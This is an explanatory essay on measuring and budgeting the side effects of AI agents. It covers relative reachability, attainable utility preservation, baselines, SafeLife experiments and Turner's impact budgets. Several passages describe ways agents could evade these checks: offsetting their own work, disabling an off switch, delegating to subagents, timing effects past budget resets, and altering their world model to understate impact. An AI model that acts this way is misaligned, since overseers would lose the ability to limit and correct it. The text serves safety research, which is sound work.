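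In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) use this kind of difficulty to argue that such a limit has no place in a theory of how people should make decisions. Either the principle requires people to ignore things they plainly should not, such as the certain death of a person, or ordinary people with limited time and information can't use it. The 340 deaths illustrate the first problem. To avoid them, a decision-maker would have to combine each small risk with all the others that belong with it, which is most of the work the principle was supposed to save.

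### The case for discounting small probabilities

Some philosophers still defend ignoring very small probabilities, because counting them also has strange results. If a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet, even a tiny chance that the promise is true could make the expected value of paying very high. A large enough promised reward could justify almost any price. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero.

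Defenders of a de minimis threshold have not agreed on where to set it. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, while Monton suggests about one in two quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller. A review trigger based on Monton's figure would exempt almost nothing.

A newer version, called tail discounting, avoids the individuation problem within a single decision. It ranks an action's possible results from worst to best and ignores only the extreme results at each end whose combined probability is below the limit. The 1% chance of losing the database would count as 1%, whether or not someone divided it into seconds. But a thousand separate decisions could each have a small tail to ignore, so the problem returns unless someone evaluates the decisions together.

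In *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, Kosonen (2024) raises another objection, that people who ignore small probabilities can be led through a series of trades, each acceptable to them at the time, that leaves them worse off for certain. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the other options are also unattractive. A theory must sometimes recommend risking almost everything for a tiny chance of a huge gain, sometimes recommend refusing a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The debate about rational choice is therefore still open.

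### Which replies work for a review trigger

A review trigger needs to do less than a theory of rational choice. It only determines what a person reviews, and a mistake near the limit may lead to no more than one unnecessary or missed review. Three replies to the critics are stronger when applied to review triggers.

The simplest defence of de minimis rules is that attention is limited. Adler considers this the most promising defence, although he says nobody has worked out which shortcuts save enough effort to justify their errors. He is more sceptical that a fixed limit makes officials easier to supervise, because the risk estimate is often open to dispute. For example, two engineers could easily disagree about whether an action had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing customer data, whereas anyone can check whether a refund exceeded $500.

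An agent's smallest actions can go ahead without review and still count towards the budget. Reviewers' limited attention justifies skipping the review of a small action, but not leaving the action out of the total. The NRC had some reason to ignore doses below 0.1 millirem, because they are impractical to measure. A payment system, by contrast, can easily add a two-cent refund to a running total.

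The second reply is to limit the total risk, as the NRC did with its collective dose. This is the strongest answer to the individuation problem because a sum doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the risk. Suppose each email an agent sends has a one-in-100,000 chance of disclosing private information. If the shop requires a review when the total reaches 1%, the review comes after 1,000 emails. Someone could divide each email's risk by recipient or by type of information, but as long as nothing is counted twice, the total stays the same.

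The sum is also a cautious estimate, because the chance that at least one of several events will happen is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. This holds even when the events are related, though the sum may then be much too high. But the sum will be wrong if the estimates added together are wrong. If the true chance is one in 10,000 per email, the review comes when the risk is already about 10%. The NRC preferred to state small doses in factors of ten because it couldn't be more precise, and estimates for a new agent may well be even less precise.

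The third reply is to set a rule in advance for how to group risks. This is weak as a principle of rational choice, because the right decision shouldn't depend on whether someone grouped risks by day or by week. A legislator or a shop can accept some arbitrariness; banking law, for example, requires cash to be added up by the business day. It matters more that the party who benefits from a low total doesn't choose the grouping.

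Even then, the grouping can be hard to define. Carr admitted that the NRC hadn't decided whether its collective limit applied to the clean-up of all nuclear sites together or to each site separately. If it applied to each site separately, 100 sites could each leave behind 900 person-rem a year and meet the limit, but the total would be 90,000 person-rem, or about 45 deaths a year. Courts try to answer much the same question after the fact with their tests for project splitting. A rule set in advance is more predictable, but it can miss connections that nobody expected.

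An impact budget can also miss small risks that add up across unrelated companies. If agents at a thousand companies hold a customer's details, and each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking them, the customer faces about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak, but no single company's budget would show that combined risk.

None of these replies justifies a filter that discards low probabilities before they are multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an investment firm gives its trading agent a budget of $5,000 in expected losses. A single trade with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion would use up the whole budget and go to review. If the firm first discarded every chance below one in 100,000, the same trade would go ahead and add nothing to the total expected loss.

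## Measuring an agent's side effects: relative reachability and attainable utility

Tons, dollars and millirem each measure one kind of effect, which somebody chose in advance. Between 2017 and 2020, AI researchers tried to define impact in general, without writing down everything people value, so that an agent would avoid damage nobody had thought to list. They used their measures as penalties during training, so a high score lowered the agent's reward instead of triggering a review. But a number that rose with every important change to the world would also make a good trigger for review.

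*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed giving an AI system the goal U = u − μR, where *u* is how well the system does its task, *R* is a penalty for its impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. The system would estimate millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, for the world as it is and for a world in which it was never switched on. The penalty would depend on how much the two sets of estimates differed. A system that seized power would probably disturb some of these quantities, so the penalty could apply even if nobody had told the system that seizing power was wrong. The proposal was theoretical, and later researchers looked for measures they could compute.

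### States, actions and rewards

Most of that later work used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. At each step the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state, and receives a reward, which is a number determined by the designer's rule. For example, a robot might earn 50 points for reaching a door. If a vase stands on the shortest route and the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot may learn to walk straight through it.

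The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but would then have to think of the lamp, the cat and everything else in the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a general penalty instead:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, b)

Here *s* is the state the agent has reached, *b* is the baseline state, *d* is a deviation measure (a rule for measuring how far apart two states are) and β is the weight of the penalty. β should be small enough that a robot will still break the eggs it needs for an omelette, but large enough that it won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

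The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and bad choices of each can cause different kinds of bad agent behavior.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. This works if nothing else changes. Krakovna and colleagues designed a small simulated restaurant to show what happens otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and the agent only has to reach a certain square. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the baseline gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. This is called interference, because the agent prevents a change that has nothing to do with its task.

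The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that world the diner also eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to take it. But a second simulation showed a different problem. A belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as the agent's impact. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This undoing of its own useful work is called offsetting. Similarly, if the shop rewarded a refund agent for resolving complaints and penalised it for money paid out, the agent might reverse each refund once the customer had closed the complaint.

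Environmental agencies face the same choice of baseline. The Interior Department's comparison with present conditions resembles the starting-state baseline, and the older comparison with a future without the project resembles the inaction baseline.

The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But comparing only the current state with this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at that step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The software therefore has to simulate the future twice, with and without the action, assuming in both cases that the agent then does nothing more.

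*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that even this isn't enough. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The paper recommends going back to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, which does give it a reason.

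But that baseline also brings back offsetting in the conveyor belt example. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that some offsetting is good, such as closing the door, which undoes a by-product of the shopping trip. Putting the vase back is bad because it undoes the purpose of the task. They found that existing baselines either allow both or prevent both. One suggested fix is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but they object that this would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They would prefer a baseline built on a map of causes and effects, which could identify the consequences of completing the task, but they could explain how this would work only for tasks with a clear end.

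### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

Relative reachability instead asks how many possible states the agent has made harder to reach. The reachability of state *y* from state *x*, written ρ(x, y), is γ^N, where *N* is the smallest number of steps from *x* to *y* and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes distant states count for less. If the agent can't get there at all, the reachability is 0. (When outcomes are partly random, the measure uses an average.) The deviation is

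d(s, b) = (1/n) Σ max(ρ(b, y) − ρ(s, y), 0)

where *s* is the actual state, *b* is the baseline state, and the sum covers all *n* possible states *y*. The "max" means that only losses count.

Suppose the only possible states are that a vase is on the table, on the floor or broken. The robot's position isn't part of the state. In one step, the robot can move the vase between the table and the floor or break it, but it can't repair a broken vase. In the baseline, the vase is on the table, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

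| Where the vase is now | Reachability of "on table" | Reachability of "on floor" | Reachability of "broken" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| On the floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.03 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.63 |

Breaking the vase therefore costs 19 times as much as moving it, although nobody told the software that vases are worth keeping.

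The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. Ten vases, each either intact or broken, have 1,024 possible states. If γ is 1, so that distance doesn't matter, breaking one vase puts half of those states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves only one state reachable, for a penalty of about 0.999, roughly twice the penalty for breaking one.

### Attainable utility preservation

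Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of goals, called auxiliary goals, that have nothing to do with the agent's task. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the reward as

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

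The symbols mean the following:

- *r(s, a)* is the ordinary task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- *n* is the number of auxiliary goals, and the sum covers all of them.
- *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the attainable utility of goal *i*, the most reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise inaction.
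- λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in a vase and watering a plant. If it did nothing now, it could still earn 8 points for the first and 6 for the second. Walking through the vase would break it and change these to 0 and 6, an average change of 4. Walking round the vase would take the robot slightly further from the flowers and closer to the plant, giving 7.8 and 6.2, an average change of 0.2. If the short route earns a task reward of 5, the detour earns 4, and the penalty weight λ is 1, the short route is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and the detour 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, so the robot takes the detour. If λ were 0.1, the values would be 4.6 and 3.98, and the robot would break the vase.

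The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. If the robot picked up a master key that let it earn 3 more points for each goal, it would receive a penalty of 3 even though it damaged nothing. This gives an agent a reason not to acquire more power than its task needs. It also discourages helpful changes that increase the agent's options.

### Tests in small grid worlds

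Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on simple simulated grids. They trained an agent for 10,000 attempts with each penalty and averaged the results of 20 runs, scoring the desired behaviour as 1 and the unsafe behaviour as 0. In a third simulation, a box was in the agent's way. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting, as in the vase example.

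| Simulation | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Unsafe (takes the dish) | Safe | Safe |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | Safe | Unsafe (puts the vase back) | Safe |
| Box | 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

In the first two simulations, a penalty with the wrong baseline was much worse than no penalty. Only in the box simulation did a penalty correct an agent that behaved badly without one, because the researchers designed the other two to expose faults in the penalties. The agent also behaved safely in all three simulations when the penalty used the attainable utility measure with the stepwise baseline.

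In a fourth simulation, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, both measures let it do so when they counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains. An agent that stays on has more options, and this increase counts as impact only when the measure includes gains.

These results show that the measures can work under very favourable conditions. The software had a perfect simulator to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The researchers also tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the behaviour they wanted, but a designer worried about unforeseen side effects would not have that score.

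### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, with billions of possible states where the earlier grids had dozens. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for tasks such as building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby do not affect the reward. The side-effect score, which the agent never sees, compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had left them alone.

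Turner and colleagues could not assign a reward to every state in a world that large. Instead, they let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number. Raising that number was the agent's only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then usually another 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty. They compared this agent with one that used the same learning method without a penalty.

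| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

They also tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in two of the three tasks where little changed by itself, but it earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, so the weakness of the starting-state baseline also appears in a much larger world.

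AUP did well for a method given no information about green cells, but its agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase when they trained on more environments. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, the opposite of the result in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

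### Work since 2020

Other researchers also used the larger SafeLife simulation in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), because earlier measures had mostly been tested in simple grids. Agents built on language models work in even more complex environments. Their possible states include everything in an inbox or a company's files, and no one can list them all.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP for such agents. They kept the comparison with a default action but replaced the attainable utilities with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller language models. They tested the method on coding tasks and text-based games.

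Other recent work does not use a general measure of impact. *RLVP* (2026) penalises particular violations that software can check. Its agents trained on a penalty alone learned to avoid violations by achieving nothing, which confirms that a task reward is important. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a simpler system in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, where whoever runs a tool can label it as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory. None of these three works tests relative reachability or the original AUP formula on an agent with access to a real inbox or bank account.

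The seven questions show how far the original measures are from a rule that an institution could enforce.

| Question | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | States that become harder for the agent to reach | Any change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals |
| Against what baseline? | The starting state, or the agent doing nothing | The agent doing nothing at this step |
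| In what unit? | Average loss of reachability, from 0 to 1 | Reward points for the auxiliary goals |
| Added up across which actors? | None; one agent only | None; one agent only |
| Over what period? | One training attempt | One training attempt |
| Measured by whom? | The software that trains the agent | The software that trains the agent |
| With what consequence? | A lower reward | A lower reward |

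### How values return

Neither measure needs a list of what people value, but each needs a list of states or goals, and the choice of list can change the result completely. Suppose a description of a room records 1,000 positions for a rug and two conditions for the cat, alive or dead. With γ at 1, gluing the rug to the floor leaves the agent able to reach only 2 of the 2,000 states, a penalty of 0.999. Killing the cat leaves 1,000 states reachable, a penalty of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people care about, with the weights learned from human feedback. That would fix the example, but the measure would then depend on information about what people value.

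A purely physical measure has the same problem. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an example in which an AI system's work slightly unbalances the Earth and, over a billion years, shifts the orbits of the planets. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be a trivial impact by comparison.

AUP's supporters can answer that it protected the green cells in SafeLife even though its auxiliary goal was close to arbitrary. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying things tends to make many different goals harder to achieve, so the damage will show up with almost any auxiliary goal. Their results only partly support this. When they replaced the compressed number with a random combination of pixels, AUP cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but made no difference in the task where the agent had to remove red cells. Some arbitrary goals evidently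 work much better than others, and a designer would have trouble telling which without a list of the side effects to avoid.

Penalizing an agent for its impact, regardless of harm, can push it towards the more harmful option. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

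Naiff and Goel reply that people agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event, though not about whether it was good. Cautious designers could also count an action as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. This reply is convincing for a review trigger, which only has to detect large changes. It doesn't show that impact can be measured without value judgments, since someone must still decide which changes matter.

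Both measures track the agent's own options, which is a more serious problem for review. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and the future-task method, a close relative of relative reachability. If the shop's agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger, it could still pursue nearly all the goals it could before, so an AUP penalty might be close to zero and trigger no review, even though the customer could be in danger. To catch this, the designer would have to include goals that depend on the customer's safety, which again means deciding what people value.

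### When doing nothing does harm

Both inaction baselines treat doing nothing as having no impact, but if an agent is driving on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where the baseline at any moment is a crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

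Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. They reasoned that an agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes that would have happened without it, so those outcomes are not its side effects. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline in which the agent harms nothing. The default baseline makes sense for an agent that finds a vase already on a conveyor belt, but much less once people depend on the agent, as passengers do when it is driving. Experts could design a safe default for each job, such as slowing down and pulling over for a driving agent, but this takes time and isn't always possible.

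For many office tasks, a better default is to hand the decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. For the refund agent, this would resemble the careful-clerk baseline and be just as hard to estimate. Wrongly refusing a refund would count as impact because a clerk would have paid it, but it would not count if the baseline were paying nothing.

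### Actions with endless consequences

Any action changes the future in countless small ways, and a few of those changes grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast should count as low impact, because many other trivial events could have swung the result and nobody could have predicted that this one would.

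Their answer is to count only predictable effects and to describe the world coarsely enough to leave out irrelevant details. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. As an agent gets better at prediction, it foresees more of these chains of events, so more of its ordinary actions look impactful. A heavy penalty then makes the agent do nothing, while a light one may fail to prevent real damage. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor remedy, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

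They suggest comparing probabilities instead of single futures. Breakfast might decide the election in one simulated future, but averaged over that day's other small disturbances, it would barely change Alice's chance of winning. Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed something similar in 2017, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no practical method based on the idea. The problem is probably less severe for a shop's software than for a robot, since deleting a file has fairly predictable effects on the other files. But for emails, purchases and other actions whose effects depend on how people respond, measuring effects too far into the future could send almost every action to review.

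### What an outside auditor would need

An accountant can check the shop's refund total against its bank statements. An impact score is harder to check because it depends on a comparison with something that did not happen. Naiff and Goel note that, in practice, an agent would calculate its impact with its own model of the world, which could be wrong. The agent would also have a reason to alter the model, because believing that its actions had little impact would leave it free to pursue its goals. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem. To avoid relying on the agent's model, an auditor would need a separate one that the agent could not change. Such a model is feasible for file deletions, which software can try out on a copy of the files, but much harder to build for messages to customers.

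Before the agent starts work, the developer would also have to fix and publish the baseline, the list of states or goals, the discount factor and how far ahead to look. Otherwise the developer could choose whichever settings gave the lowest score, as factory owners may choose the 24 months that suit them under the American emission rules. The auxiliary goal in SafeLife would be poorly suited to publication because it was the output of a neural network and nobody could say in words what it rewarded.

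Records of what an agent did are easier to share. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses such records to evaluate agents without knowing their goals. It estimates empowerment, which is how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. An outsider with the logs could repeat the calculation, although the logs might contain private information and developers might learn to game the score. But empowerment measures control, not damage. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent could destroy one object, replace it with another and have as much control as before.

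An auditor might do better with a measure that openly relies on human judgment. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate model on people's ratings of how much impact actions have. The auditor could test this model by asking other people to rate a fresh sample of actions and comparing their ratings with the model's, without examining how the agent represents the world. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, so the sample would have to come from the agent's recent work.

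The score could also be fairly rough if it served only to trigger review. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of simply subtracting it from the reward. The auditor would then only need to sample actions that scored below the limit and count how many a person would have wanted to see first, rather than confirm that an action's impact was 0.63.

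## Turning an impact measure into a budget

A penalty alone does not limit impact. In the AUP formula, the weight λ sets how much task reward an agent loses per point of impact, so an agent will accept any amount of impact if it expects enough reward. A budget needs a unit of impact, a maximum number of units and a rule for adding them up. Alex Turner included all three when he first proposed AUP in 2018.

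### One paperclip's worth of impact

An AUP score of 0.25 means little alone, because it depends on the list of auxiliary goals and on how far ahead the software looks. Turner suggested comparing every action with a very small one. The designer gives the agent a device that uses a little energy to make one paperclip, and the software calculates the AUP penalty for switching it on. That penalty, *I*, is one unit of impact. An agent with a budget of *N* units then judges each plan by

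score = u − (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ) / (N × I)

where *u* is how well the plan does the task, from 0 to 1, and each *P* is the penalty for one action.

Doing nothing carries no penalty, so it never scores below 0. A plan that uses more than *N* units scores below 0 even if it does the task perfectly, so the agent does nothing instead. The formula also penalizes impact within the budget, so a plan that improves the task score by 0.3 is worth carrying out only if it uses less than 30% of the budget.

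In one of Turner's examples, an agent whose task is to paint a square red can do so by knocking over a bucket, or it can walk through a one-way door into a closet. The four auxiliary goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Painting the square rules out one of the four, for a penalty of 0.25. Entering the closet rules out two, because the agent can no longer paint the square or get out, for a penalty of 0.5. If *I* is 0.5 and *N* is 1, painting scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, entering the closet scores 0 − 1 = −1, and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the square and then stops.

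A budget is not much use if the agent can prevent people from enforcing it. Turner considered an agent that expects, with 95% probability, that someone will switch it off. It has three auxiliary goals that it can achieve only while it is on. Disabling the switch would raise its ability to achieve each from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, for a penalty of 0.95. With the same unit and budget, that is 1.9 times the budget, so the agent leaves the switch alone. This works only if the software looks far enough ahead. If it compares a single step and the shutdown is five minutes away, the penalty for preventing it is close to zero.

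The agent's past impact must also count against its budget. Suppose each attempt at a task uses 10% of the budget and usually fails. If the total restarted at zero with each new plan, an agent that kept failing could keep trying forever. Turner therefore counted all past penalties against any plan that involves acting. The total resets only after a long period, and he suggested 100 years. An agent that has used up its budget stops. Turner's design has no reviewer, but a company could add one by requiring a person to approve each new budget.

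The size of the unit depends on the agent's situation. Making a paperclip uses about a tenth of the supply of a robot with one metre of wire, but almost none of the supply of a robot in a wire factory. The software therefore recalculates the unit at every step and keeps the smallest positive value found so far, so the budget can shrink but not grow. It also gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. An outsider can't look up the unit because it comes from the agent's own model of the world.

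### Why smaller steps don't help

Under Turner's budget, an agent can't lower its total by splitting an action into smaller steps. Suppose an action reduces the reward the agent could earn for some auxiliary goal from 8 to 5. The table shows three ways to go from 8 to 5.

| Route from 8 to 5 | Sum of the changes | Sum of the squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 3 | 9 |
| Three steps: 8 → 7 → 6 → 5 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
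| Two steps: 8 → 9 → 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 16 = 17 |

The middle column never falls below 3, whatever the route. This is the triangle inequality, which for any three numbers is

|x − z| ≤ |x − y| + |y − z|

This property holds for each auxiliary goal, so it also holds for their average. The last column shows that it depends on the formula. If the designer squared each change to penalize large impacts more heavily, an agent could cut its penalty by two thirds by making the same change in three equal steps instead of one.

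The agent can't reduce the total by undoing its work either. Going from 8 to 5 and back to 8 adds 6 to the total, although the net change is zero. This rules out the kind of offsetting in which an agent puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt to reduce its penalty.

The inequality applies only if each comparison begins where the previous one ended. If an agent opens a door, walks across a room and sits down, the software first compares opening the door with doing nothing. It then compares opening the door and walking across the room with opening the door alone, and finally compares all three actions with the first two. In each case it assumes that the agent does nothing for the rest of the plan.

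A single agent with a single running total therefore gains nothing by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If forty refunds of $499 leave the shop in the same position as one refund of $19,960, they use at least as much of the budget. A dollar budget already works this way for money. Turner's result extends it to effects that have no natural unit, which neither the European size limits nor the American significance factors could do.

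Unlike dollars, the penalties for separate steps may add up to more than the penalty for the whole route. The developer could therefore lower the total by recording several steps as one action. The route 8 → 9 → 5, for example, has a penalty of 5 when recorded as two actions but 3 when recorded as one. The developer would therefore also have to define in advance what counts as one action. Errors also accumulate, because the formula turns every change into a positive number. If the estimates wrongly show a change of 0.01 at each of 1,000 harmless steps, the total will include 10 points of impact that never happened.

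The proof also assumes that nobody resets the total or rounds small penalties down to zero. Turner acknowledged that an agent might delay its effects until after the period ends, like a refund agent that waits until midnight. He suggested also penalising any step that doesn't help with the task, but didn't prove that this would be enough.

### Effects through another system

The inequality covers an agent that divides its work into steps, but not one that passes work to another AI system. Armstrong raised this objection in a series of posts in 2020. Better estimates would not resolve it, because the objection is to what the penalty is defined to measure.

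AUP measures how well the agent itself could achieve various goals. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong calls such a measure indexical, meaning it is defined relative to one agent. His earlier proposal is non-indexical because it measures variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, which is the same whoever changed it.

The choice of baseline also matters. The stepwise baseline compares the agent's last action with doing nothing at that step, so an agent that did nothing gets a penalty of zero, even if a system it built earlier is still changing things. In its simplest form, this baseline has the same gap with every impact measure.

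With the inaction baseline, the world used for comparison contains nothing the agent built. If the agent builds another system, a non-indexical measure therefore counts everything that system does. An indexical measure counts those effects only if they change the agent's own abilities, so the other system might become very powerful while the agent appears no more capable than before.

| Measure | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
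|---|---|---|
| Millions of quantities | Misses the other system's later effects | Counts them |
| Relative reachability | Misses them | Still detects lost options |
| AUP | Misses them | Still detects lost abilities, but can miss gains in power |

Armstrong's summary, *Subagents and impact measures*, concludes that the objection weakens AUP more than relative reachability. AUP is meant to stop an agent from gaining too much power but can miss those gains, while relative reachability still stops an agent from losing options, as intended. A commenter replied that the two measures have the same formal flaw and differ only in what their designers want from them.

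Another commenter defended the stepwise baseline, arguing that with the usual simulations of delayed effects, the agent would be penalized for the other system's effects when it built that system. This works only if the auxiliary goals take those effects into account. For example, a goal about pressing a red button would have to count presses by any system, not just the agent's own.

Armstrong doubted that designers could write such goals in general, because they would first have to define what counts as another system, which he thought might be impossible. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the software only has to recognise the situation before the other system exists. Armstrong also pointed out that the penalty for building the system has to be larger than the penalty for doing the task safely, and neither of them showed that it would be.

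Turner tried replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalising the agent only for becoming better able to do that task. Armstrong replied that this did not fix the problem, since doing nothing still carried no penalty. Turner largely agreed, but he expected a better design to solve it, as better designs had solved earlier problems with AUP.

Reviewers in the Alignment Newsletter (2020), a weekly research digest, were less hopeful. Rohin Shah wrote that AUP measures a proxy for power that fails when an agent optimises against it. His co-reviewer Flo suggested looking at power from people's point of view instead of the agent's.

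More generally, AUP depends on what the agent could do, so an agent can change its score by limiting its own future choices, whether or not it builds anything. A commenter on *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) called this a key problem in impact measurement. The commenter thought that solving it without bringing back interference or offsetting would bring researchers a lot closer to dealing with Armstrong's objection.

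Some later work relies less on AUP. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate goals in a fixed order of priority. Low impact, measured by a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs, comes fourth, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, but above the task. The designer therefore doesn't need an impact penalty to protect the off switch.

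An institution can avoid part of the problem by measuring effects where they occur. Banks do this with cash, and a shop's payment system can do it with refunds. Both methods are non-indexical in Armstrong's sense, but they work because someone has already decided that cash or refunds are what matter, and AUP was meant to avoid that decision.

### Raising the limit gradually

Someone still has to choose the size of the budget. Turner proposes starting with a very low budget and raising it until the agent does something useful. The danger is that the agent will go straight from doing nothing to doing something catastrophic. In 2020, he worked out conditions under which this can't happen.

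He analysed a single number *R*, the impact allowance, in the formula

score = u − impact / R

Suppose the agent can do nothing, carry out a useful plan with a task score of 0.7 and an impact of 1, or carry out a catastrophic plan with a task score of 1 and an impact of 10. The catastrophic plan has the highest task score because the designer's definition of the task leaves out much of what people care about.

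| Allowance *R* | Do nothing | Useful plan | Catastrophic plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −9 | Nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −4 | Useful plan |
| 20 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.5 | Useful plan |
| 40 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.75 | Catastrophic plan |

The useful plan becomes the best choice when *R* passes about 1.4, and the catastrophic plan becomes the best choice when *R* passes 30, so the designer can overshoot the first value by a factor of about 20 without disaster. If *R* were instead a strict limit on impact, the agent would choose the plan with the highest task score among those with an impact of at most *R*. It would then choose the catastrophic plan as soon as *R* reached 10.

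In practice nobody knows every plan available to the agent, so Turner looked for a guarantee that requires less information. Suppose acceptable plans have task scores between 0.4 and 0.7 and impacts of at most 1, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. The best acceptable plan beats anything that scores below 0.4 once *R* passes 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe has a task score of at most 1, so it cannot beat doing nothing until *R* passes 10. If the designer raises *R* by less than threefold each time and stops when the agent becomes useful, the designer is sure to find an acceptable plan before a catastrophic one.

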